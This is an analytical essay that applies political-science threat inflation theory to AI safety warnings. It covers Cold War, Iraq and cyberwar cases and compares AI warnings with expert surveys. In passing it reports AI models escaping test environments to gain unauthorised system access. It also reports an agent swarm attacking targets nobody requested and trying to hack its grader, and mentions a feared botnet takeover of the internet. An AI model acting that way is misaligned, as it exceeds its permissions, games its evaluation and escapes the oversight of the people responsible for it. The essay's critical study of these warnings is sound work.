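# Threat inflation theory and AI safety advocacy: how to judge whether the warnings are exaggerated

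## What threat inflation means and who is warning about AI

Threat inflation is an effort by elites to create concern about a danger beyond the scope and urgency a disinterested analysis would justify. The term comes from political science, where scholars use it mostly to study how governments win public support for wars and weapons programmes. Thrall and Cramer (2009) adopted this definition as a baseline in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, though they admitted that several contributors to the volume found it imperfect.

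Critics now make much the same accusation against people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. The warnings grew much louder in September 2026, when a researcher publicly resigned from a leading AI company and the heads of two such companies called for a slowdown a few days later.

Each part of the definition is hard to apply to AI. "Elites" need not hold public office, so they can include a chief executive or a famous scientist. "Scope and urgency" mean how bad the threat is and how soon it will come, and a speaker can be right about one while overstating the other. "Disinterested analysis" is the hardest part, because it requires an analyst who knows the subject well and has no stake in the answer, and many of the people who know the most advanced AI systems best work for the companies that build them. The definition also requires an effort to raise concern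 beyond what is justified. This distinguishes inflation from threat emphasis, in which a speaker appeals to fear about a danger they believe is as great as they say.

### Kaufmann's four markers

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, listed four signs that distinguish threat inflation from an analyst's ordinary caution. He considered any one of them sufficient. He found all four in the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq, and the examples here come from that case.

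1. **Claims beyond what disinterested experts find plausible.** Officials portrayed Saddam Hussein as nearly impossible to deter, when few experts doubted that the United States had deterred him since 1991.
2. **Worst-case claims across unrelated questions.** Officials took the gravest view of his links to al-Qaeda, his nuclear programme and his appetite for risk, although the answer to one of these says little about the others.
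3. **Double standards of evidence.** The administration publicised intelligence that supported its case and suppressed intelligence that did not.
4. **Circular logic.** Officials cited Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

The second marker works because an analyst with no stake in the outcome tends to overestimate some things and underestimate others, so a long run of errors in the same direction needs an explanation.

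### How inflation happens, and where it starts

Thrall and Cramer describe threat inflation as a simple chain. Elites perceive a threat, work out how to present it, and take that presentation to the news media, or the marketplace of ideas, where in theory open debate weeds out false and self-serving claims. The last step is winning over public opinion and policy. Many attempts fail, and much of the research is about why some succeed.

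Scholars disagree about where in this chain the problem begins. Realists place it at the start, in uncertainty. Leaders can never be sure what another state intends, so they plan for the worst, and what looks like inflation in hindsight was often a reasonable disagreement about how likely the worst was. As Thrall and Cramer present it, the realist position also casts doubt on Kaufmann's first marker, because it may be impossible to know at the time where the range of plausible estimates ends. Better intelligence helps somewhat, but many realists think there is no cure.

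Psychological explanations of threat inflation focus on how leaders process what they learn. Some biases are shortcuts in reasoning, such as the fundamental attribution error, in which people attribute a rival's arms purchases to an aggressive character and their own to circumstances. Other biases protect the ego or justify an earlier decision, so a leader can make self-serving claims and sincerely believe that they serve the country. Some psychologists also trace threat inflation to the public, because the same biases make people receptive to worst-case talk.

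Constructivists, like psychologists, start with how elites perceive threats, but they trace those perceptions to a society's history, identity and norms. They too try to explain the public's views, by looking at how certain arguments become so dominant that hardly anyone disputes them.

Domestic political explanations focus on the middle of the chain, where elites design and sell the message. Elites may have electoral, bureaucratic, personal or material reasons to promote a threat. Whether they succeed depends on political manoeuvring, lobbies and how the press behaves.

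Most scholars accept that several causes operate at once, but the differences matter because each cause suggests a different remedy. Suppose the head of an AI company overstates a danger. If they do so because nobody can yet tell what an AI system will do, the remedy is better measurement. If they do so because they have spent their career among people who share the same fears, reviewers from outside that circle would help more. If they do so because they are about to sell shares, better measurement will help little unless someone else does it. Critics who call AI warnings "marketing" are giving a domestic political explanation, often without considering the other three.

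### Who the advocates are and what they want

AI safety advocacy means public efforts by nonprofits, academics, company leaders and former employees to prompt action against catastrophic risks from AI. Most of their claims concern one of three dangers. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control may follow if such a system becomes too capable for people to correct or shut down. Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to do harm, such as attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon, and it can happen even when the system works as intended. Some advocates also warn of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

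Company leaders also warn of several dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists loss of control, misuse and serious economic disruption. According to Revell's *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (2026), Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, said that losing control of alignment or concentrating too much power could derail progress. Evidence for one of these dangers is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, if a model helps a criminal write malicious software, that doesn't show whether it would resist its developers.

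The requests vary just as much. The mildest is for more research. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. It leaves open whether anyone should use those tools. Other advocates want outside inspectors in the companies, or a law under which the government tests new models and can block unsafe ones. Stronger requests are for a deliberate slowdown or, beyond that, an outright pause, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for in a 2023 open letter.

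Nonprofits and academics who make these demands mostly do not sell AI, but companies that issue warnings do. Talk of danger can make a company's product sound powerful, and new rules may burden its competitors more than itself, though strict enough rules would badly hurt its own business. The same warning therefore needs different scrutiny depending on who makes it. Employees fall somewhere in between. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so it would be a mistake to read the statement as staff speaking up against their management.

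### The events of September 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the two of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and improves itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the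 company had no plan yet.

Coxon gave more detail the next day to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would end up cutting corners. His resignation, which came at some cost to him, is therefore good evidence of what one insider believed but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had already done something wrong.

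Amodei published his essay on Saturday, September 12. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. Two developments changed his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI; he wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

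He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law hinders such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that "pacing" did not mean halting.

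Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). On Sunday he added that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of safety requirements but saw no need to wait for one. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right"; Anthropic is a major customer for his data-centre capacity (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

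Journalists changed the warnings a little when reporting them. Amodei had given a range of 6 to 12 months for what a swarm "could be capable of", but Berkowitz told readers that rogue agents could take over the internet "in as little as six months". The Associated Press report that Fortune carried softened Coxon's warning. He had written that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the report attributed that belief to "some" of them. Anyone judging a warning should check the original wording, because the reporter may have added the exaggeration or the caution.

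Politicians disagreed, though not strictly along party lines. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, called for urgent action to slow development. President Trump said there would be "more good than bad" from AI and wrote that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president. Vice President Vance acknowledged the risks but told reporters that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a Trojan horse" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya took the essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed the idea of regulation but objected to who was calling for it. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, an objection that holds even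 if Amodei was sincere.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll report from September 18, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarised a survey of 2,140 US adults from later that month, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly". Both polls were taken after the warnings, so they cannot show how much of the worry the warnings caused.

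At the end of November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its proposals for legislation include risk assessments, testing and audits, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is a real but modest sacrifice for the company.

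### Why the theory may not fit

Scholars developed the theory of threat inflation by studying governments that wanted wars or weapons, from the "missile gap" of the Cold War to the Iraq War. Kaufmann argues that the campaign for the Iraq War succeeded partly because the administration controlled the intelligence agencies and the president had authority in foreign policy. AI safety advocates have neither advantage, and in September 2026 the president was arguing against them. The officials in Kaufmann's study also wanted to invade another country, whereas the advocates wanted restraint, and the companies among them wanted it for their own industry.

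Still, the parallel partly holds. The definition of threat inflation doesn't require the elites to be in government, and AI companies have something like the advantage that the White House had over its critics, because they hold the best evidence about their own unreleased models and largely decide what to publish. Anthropic has promised to give evaluators a desk in its building and the right to publish their findings, which would reduce that advantage.

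The old theory may better fit a different AI warning, about losing to China. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said in the same week. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China" in the same message that asked for safety testing. Classic cases of threat inflation involve a foreign rival, a race and a call to build faster. Coxon told Mills that the industry had "maybe excessive paranoia of China", and that this can help to justify pushing ahead. A reader who applies the four markers to people who want to slow AI down should apply them just as strictly to people who want to speed it up.

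Most AI warnings, unlike the claims about Iraq, concern systems that nobody has built yet. The Iraq claims were about weapons that either existed or did not, and Kaufmann argues that the information to debunk nearly all of those claims was available before the war. A few AI warnings do come with dates. Amodei's 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027, although his wording, "could be capable", means people could still dispute whether he was right.

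For these reasons the theory is more useful as a series of separate checks than as a single judgment. The historical cases come first because they show what inflation looked like where scholars have been able to examine the record. The next checks are how a warning compares with the range of expert opinion, whether it relies on worst-case reasoning, and whether it infers hostile intent from capability. After those come whether public debate would correct an exaggeration, who gains from the warning, and how to tell sincere error from deliberate exaggeration. The remaining steps are to separate threat inflation from moral panic and technology panic, to test whether the proposed response is proportionate, and to consider the harm of dismissing a warning that turns out to be true.

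## The Cold War, Iraq and cyberwar cases behind the theory

In most of the cases behind threat inflation theory, the United States government, or people close to it, misjudged an enemy. Some of the misjudgments were guesses about things nobody in Washington could see. In the Iraq case, officials had better information and left it out.

### The bomber gap, 1955–58

In the mid-1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers. Much of the alarm came from an air display in 1955. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official history, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bison bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations, so observers thought they saw at least twenty. Analysts allowed for aircraft out of service on any given day and concluded that there might be forty Bisons, when there were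 probably only ten.

According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the intelligence agencies projected between 1955 and 1957 that the Soviet Union would build a force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, which could attack North America. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 used as refuelling tankers. In an estimate of March 1956, which the CIA history reprints, the analysts called their evidence "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary" and admitted that they were relying partly on guesses about what Soviet leaders would think they needed.

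Congress heard a more confident version in 1956, when Senator Stuart Symington held three months of hearings. Symington was a Democrat with presidential ambitions who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the hearings gave an extremely bleak picture, with the Soviets already ahead in bombers of the same class as the American B-52.

That July, the U-2, a new high-altitude spy plane, photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. The photographs showed no Bisons at any of them. According to the C&E Museum, the White House used the photographs to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52s. But the secrecy that had helped the exaggeration along now made an honest correction hard to believe. The CIA could not reveal its source, and when it lowered its figures in November, some members of Congress suspected that someone was slanting the numbers.

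The correction was also slow. The CIA memo *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (May 1957) put the number in service at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears (the other Soviet heavy bomber). The forecast for that summer had been about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears. Officials doubted that the Soviets would have 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but they advised against an immediate revision because they expected better evidence within months.

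Kaufmann's markers fit this case poorly. All the agencies at first accepted the Air Force's projections, so the claims did not go beyond what most experts with access to the evidence believed. The Soviets had also deliberately misled the agencies.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

A worse scare began as the first one faded. In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Until then, American analysts had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", they moved their estimate to 1958 or 1959. In December 1957, they estimated that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, but it turned out to have four.

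The CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970) includes a talking paper from 1968 that explains the error. Analysts could monitor missile tests fairly well, but they had almost no evidence of how many missiles the Soviets were producing or where they were deploying them. They concluded that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean that no missiles were deployed. This was reasonable when they could see so little of the country, but it made their forecasts depend on assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted. In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the estimates, said that his analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the threat seemed too important to leave them out.

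The Air Force consistently gave the highest figures, while Army and Navy intelligence gave lower ones that turned out to be closer to the truth. When the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had run into problems, while the Air Force thought it was working and the Soviets were already deploying it. The Air Force had a stake in the estimates, since a large Soviet force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles.

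Satellite photographs settled most of the dispute in 1961. That September, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, believing that the Soviets had about 50 and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

By then John F. Kennedy had already made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign, having spoken of it as a senator in August 1958. The intelligence estimates were secret, but both defenders and critics of the Eisenhower administration cited their general conclusions in public. According to the encyclopedia entry *Missile gap*, the columnist Joseph Alsop cited "classified intelligence" in 1959 when he predicted that the Soviets would have up to 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. The highest figure for 1963 in the national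 estimate of August 1960 was 700. Kennedy had better grounds for his general claim than Alsop had for his number, because at the time of the election the agencies still expected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961.

In *What was the Missile Gap?*, the CIA calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", a verdict in which it has an obvious interest. British analysts made more accurate ICBM forecasts from much the same raw intelligence, so the American figures were not the only ones analysts could have reached.

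Only some of the errors made the Soviets look stronger than they were. The table below compares forecasts with later counts. The figures come from Garthoff, except the February 1960 forecast, which comes from the CIA talking paper.

| Date of forecast | What analysts expected | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | At most 150, plus 50 tankers |
| 1954–57 | About 700 jet medium bombers by 1958 | More than twice as many by 1960 |
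| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961 | 4 |
| 1960 | 250 medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers, then no growth | 709 by mid-1964 |
| December 1960 (Air Force only) | Up to 1,200 ICBMs by mid-1965 | 209 |
| 1964 | 400–700 ICBMs by mid-1970 | 1,371 |

Up to 1961, the agencies overestimated the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States and underestimated those aimed at Europe and Asia. Garthoff attributes this to mirror-imaging, assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. American planners cared most about intercontinental war, so they expected Soviet planners to spend their money on it too, but the Soviets were more worried about the American and allied forces close to their borders. Later in the 1960s, the agencies also underestimated Soviet ICBMs, and even the Air Force's figure for 1970 was too low.

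This matters for Kaufmann's second marker, a run of worst-case claims on unrelated questions. Taken alone, the ICBM forecasts of 1957 to 1961 would look like such a run, but the full record looks more like analysts repeatedly making the same wrong assumption. Garthoff does report, though, that they leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought it prudent. He was a CIA analyst in those years, which may have influenced his judgment that the agency's record was probably the best of any.

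### Team B, 1976

The low forecasts of the 1960s left the CIA open to accusations of complacency. By 1975, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBM launchers. President Ford's board of outside advisers wanted a second opinion, and in 1976 CIA director George Bush allowed panels of outsiders to review the intelligence. The panel on Soviet aims became known as Team B.

Team B's task was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimates suggested, according to the excerpts in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025). Its sponsors had in effect asked it to argue one side.

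Team B's main complaint was that the CIA relied too much on "hard" data such as satellite photographs and neglected "soft" data such as military doctrine. Like Garthoff, the panel accused analysts of mirror-imaging, but it thought that the habit hid Soviet aggression, whereas Garthoff thinks that it hid the Soviets' worries about their own borders. The panel argued that Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and wrongly assumed that the Soviets did too, when Soviet leaders had concluded that they could fight such a war and win it. It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

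It is hard to think of anything the Soviets could plausibly have done that would have counted against Team B's view of them. The panel saw their risk-taking, as in Angola, as a sign of what was coming, and said that when they were cautious they were waiting until they were stronger. It described détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, as a Soviet strategy for weakening the West.

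Team B's treatment of submarine detection is the best-known example. Navies mostly find submarines by sound. Team B knew that the Soviets had researched other methods extensively, but it had no evidence that they had deployed one. The panel found this absence difficult to understand and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed such systems. The missile analysts had argued only that a lack of evidence did not prove there were no missiles, whereas Team B treated a lack of evidence as a hint that the system existed. Finding a system would also have supported Team B's case, so no search result could have weakened it. This comes close to Kaufmann's fourth marker, circular logic, because Team B's belief in Soviet ambitions led it to suspect that the system existed, and the system would then have confirmed that belief.

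The panel's forecasts were poor. According to the encyclopedia entry *Team B*, the panel believed the Soviet Union had a large and growing economy and expected a rapid military expansion, including perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the Soviets actually had 235. The entry also quotes Garthoff's later judgment that virtually all of the panel's criticisms "proved to be wrong".

The best evidence on Soviet intentions came after the Cold War. History News Network's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a 1995 study, based on those interviews, which found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Soviet fear of an American first strike. One general recalled a 1972 exercise at which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, trembled when asked to push a button and wanted to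 know whether it was definitely an exercise. Former officials have reasons to present their side as defensive, so their memories are not conclusive, but these accounts don't fit Team B's picture of leaders confident that they could win.

Team B still has defenders, including the National Institute for Public Policy. In its introduction to the excerpts, the institute credits the panel with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and argues that American analysts still make some of the same mistakes. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, the Senate Intelligence Committee considered outside review legitimate and accepted some of the criticisms, especially on technical matters. But it objected that the members of the panel on Soviet aims all came from one segment of opinion, and that a one-sided version of the secret exercise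 had leaked to the press.

### Iraq, 2002–03

The Iraq case is the one that Kaufmann built his markers on, and it fits them best. He counts four main arguments in the Bush administration's case for war:

- Saddam Hussein would attack Americans almost regardless of the risk to himself.
- He was cooperating with al-Qaeda and had helped with the attacks of September 11, 2001.
- He was close to having nuclear weapons.
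- He had chemical and biological weapons that could devastate American civilians or troops.

Kaufmann concludes that almost none of this held up. To make the first claim, officials had to reverse their view before 2002 that Iraq was a regional danger they could contain. Condoleezza Rice, later Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that any Iraqi attempt to use weapons of mass destruction would bring "national obliteration". In October 2002, the intelligence agencies still thought Iraq was unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked.

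The administration did have some outside support. Kenneth Pollack, an Iraq analyst whose book persuaded many liberals, argued from seven of Hussein's past decisions that he was reckless. Kaufmann examines all seven and finds that none strongly supports the claim. Hussein underestimated Iran in 1980, for example, but so did most of the major powers. Still, many readers who distrusted the White House trusted Pollack, and to them the experts would have seemed divided.

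The link to September 11 rested on a supposed meeting in Prague between one of the hijackers and an Iraqi intelligence officer. A single informant had reported it, and Czech intelligence did not find him credible. The FBI and CIA concluded that the meeting had not happened. Vice President Cheney nevertheless called the report "credible" in September 2002. Officials also pointed to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a militant connected with an Islamist group in northern Iraq. That group operated outside Baghdad's control and sought to overthrow Hussein.

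The nuclear claim mattered most, because only a nuclear attack could frighten Americans more than September 11 had. Officials said publicly that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The CIA thought Iraq would need at least four to eight years to produce enough material for a bomb, and the Defense Department thought it would need five or more with foreign help.

The main physical evidence was a shipment of aluminum tubes. Rice said they were "only really suited" to nuclear programmes, meaning for use in centrifuges that enrich uranium. Kaufmann reports that analysts at the CIA and the Departments of Energy and State had already concluded that the evidence did not support this. Iraq had stopped using that alloy for centrifuges before 1991. The tubes' coating suited rockets but not centrifuges, and the tubes matched parts for ammunition that Iraq had used for fifteen years. Iraq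 had also ordered 120,000 of them, far too many for enrichment but a reasonable number for artillery.

*Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) adds an example of circular logic. In September 2002, the New York Times ran a front-page story about the tubes that relied entirely on anonymous administration sources. Cheney then cited the story on television as evidence, and viewers would have thought it independently confirmed the administration's claims.

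The administration kept secret some forty caveats and dissents in the classified intelligence estimate of October 2002, so the public did not see how uncertain the intelligence was. From December 2002 to March 2003, international inspectors worked in Iraq almost without hindrance and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. After the war, David Kay, who led the American search for weapons, reported that Hussein had still wanted nuclear weapons, as the administration had claimed, but that the searchers had found no significant steps to build them after 1998.

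Public debate did not correct these claims in time. Kaufmann writes that the administration convinced a majority of Americans that only preventive war could deal with Iraq. President Bush acknowledged in September 2003 that there was no evidence of Hussein's involvement in the September 11 attacks, but Brito and Watkins cite a 2006 poll in which more than 40% of Americans still believed Hussein had been personally involved.

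The timing makes it hard to explain all this as caution. Kaufmann argues that top officials had been determined to remove Hussein since early 2001, more than a year before they made their public case. An intelligence official who supported the war said the other arguments for it lacked resonance: "You needed something that inspired fear."

### Cyberwar, 2008–11

Brito and Watkins, then researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, thought the same thing was happening with computer security. Senator Carl Levin had said that the effects of cyberattacks could approach those of weapons of mass destruction, and members of Congress were proposing more spending and new rules for private networks.

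Their main example is a December 2008 report by a commission that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, convened. The commission called cybersecurity "a battle we are losing" and urged the government to regulate cyberspace. As evidence, it listed cases of espionage against government computers and noted that outsiders probed the Defense Department's systems hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins reply that probing a network is like trying a doorknob to see whether it is locked. An unskilled hacker can do it, and the count does not show how many people got in. They also object that advocates used attacks on government systems to argue for regulating private ones.

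The commission had received classified briefings, so the public could not check the evidence behind its conclusions. Brito and Watkins saw a parallel with Iraq. They also warned of a "cyber-industrial complex" of contractors who would promote demand for the protection they sold.

A contributor to the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy thought Brito and Watkins went too far. In *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, the writer accepts the comparison with doorknobs but adds that someone whose doorknob rattles thousands of times a day lives in a bad neighbourhood. The writer also says the pair missed verified attacks on infrastructure such as water systems. The writer concedes that too much secrecy makes spending hard to justify and that large contractors wanted the money, but argues that researchers were discussing the problem long before the contractors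 arrived and that the profit motive does not make the problem unreal.

The point about contractors is correct, and it applies to any warning from someone who stands to gain. Other parts of the reply are weaker. The writer argues that accidents such as the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States show what attackers could do on purpose. This shows that such an attack is possible, but not how likely it is. The writer also compares demanding figures on cyber threats to demanding an open count of foreign spies before funding the CIA, and would rather rely on experts. After Iraq, many readers would want to know which experts, and whether anyone had left out their dissents.

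Brito and Watkins also overreach when they compare the cyberwar warnings with Iraq. They show that advocates gave the public little evidence, whereas Kaufmann showed that officials suppressed evidence against their own claims, which is a much more serious charge. Later events have not settled whether the cyberwar warnings were exaggerated. Hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine for several hours in December 2015, and attackers using AI became much more active in the autumn of 2026, but no cyberattack has yet come close to the effects that Levin described.

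### Secrecy, a named enemy and a policy chosen in advance

Secrecy affected all of these cases, though in different ways. It kept the U-2 photographs, which would have calmed people, out of public view. It also hid the doubts about Iraq and made the cyber warnings impossible to check. An outsider who cannot see what AI companies know about their unreleased models has no grounds for assuming that this knowledge would be either reassuring or alarming.

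The Cold War and Iraq cases also had a named enemy, which let people fill gaps in the evidence with beliefs about the enemy's character. Cyber warnings were about both criminals and foreign governments. Warnings about misalignment involve no foreign enemy, but claims about what a future AI system will want can fill gaps in the evidence in the same way.

Iraq is the only case with clear evidence that officials chose the policy first and the threat claims afterwards. Team B's sponsors wanted a more alarming estimate, and the Air Force wanted bombers, but Kent's analysts did not even want to give a number. AI advocates also differ in when they settled on a policy. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause years before the incidents of 2026, whereas Amodei supported a slowdown only after them. A warning from someone who committed to a policy early may still be true, but the early commitment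 is a good reason to ask what evidence would have changed the speaker's mind.

How long an error lasted depended heavily on what the claim was about. Photographs showed within about four years that the bomber and missile gaps were exaggerated, because people can count aircraft and launchers. Team B's claims concerned what Soviet leaders intended, and the best evidence against them came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Some AI warnings are closer to the missile claims, because outside evaluators can test whether and how often a model breaks out of a test environment. A warning about the goals of a system that nobody has built yet is closer to Team B's claims, and a reader may have to judge it long before anyone can check it.

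## Comparing a warning with the range of expert opinion

Kaufmann's first marker of threat inflation is a claim that goes beyond what disinterested experts find plausible. In AI, well-qualified people disagree so widely that almost any claim has some expert support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control an AI far more capable than people). If those two estimates set the limits, almost no warning would fall outside them. A better test is how many experts agree with each part of the warning.

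### Probability, date, severity and remedy

Most warnings contain a probability, a date, a severity and a remedy, and each needs its own check.

The date in a warning can easily change when others repeat it. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, quotes an exchange between Coxon and Hubinger. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" and gave no probability. Hubinger agreed with him, but put his own estimate at more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) then reported that three Anthropic researchers were warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Combining Hubinger's 10% with Coxon's date produces a stronger claim than either of them made.

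A warning can also become more severe when others repeat it. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei sees a 25% chance of the future going "really, really badly", and adds in brackets that this means "our existence". His own words could also cover disasters that most people survive.

People often repeat a probability without the condition it was based on. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, estimated the chance of catastrophe assuming business as usual. People who warn in order to prompt action usually describe what would happen if nobody acted, so their number is not a forecast of what will happen.

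Experts who agree about the danger may still disagree about the remedy. *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories, asks only for the tools to slow AI development. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He wants companies to "just slow down" and thinks they exaggerate how much they need to coordinate first. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. "Slowing or stopping" covers everything from Amodei's proposal to a ban, so the survey is better evidence of support for a slowdown than for a halt.

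### What experts have told researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the October 2023 survey. A team at University College London (UCL) asked a very different question in the summer of 2024, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body.

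| Study | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals (15% of those invited); 1,321 of them saw this question | The chance that AI will one day bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| UCL, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers (about 4% of those invited); 3,718 of them answered this question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk; 11% named malicious use, the most common answer |
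| AAAI, published March 2025 | 475 AI researchers | Whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 international experts | The chance of each of 24 AI risks having catastrophic results by 2030 if business continues as usual | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |

The wording and figures for the AI Impacts question come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median better represents the typical researcher's view because a minority with very high estimates pulls up the mean. Still, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

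Two other sources provide information that a single percentage leaves out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes forecasts from May and June 2026, when the institute asked its expert panel about harms such as losses from cybercrime and large economies sliding into authoritarianism. For many questions, the panel had to assume a particular speed of AI progress, which helps to separate people who think AI is dangerous from people who merely think it is coming soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of research by a large international group of experts. Its references include a paper arguing that AI could disempower humanity soon and another that treats talk of existential risk as a form of hype. Because the report is not a poll, a reader can use it to see which arguments specialists take seriously, but not how many specialists accept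 each one.

### Why the surveys seem to disagree

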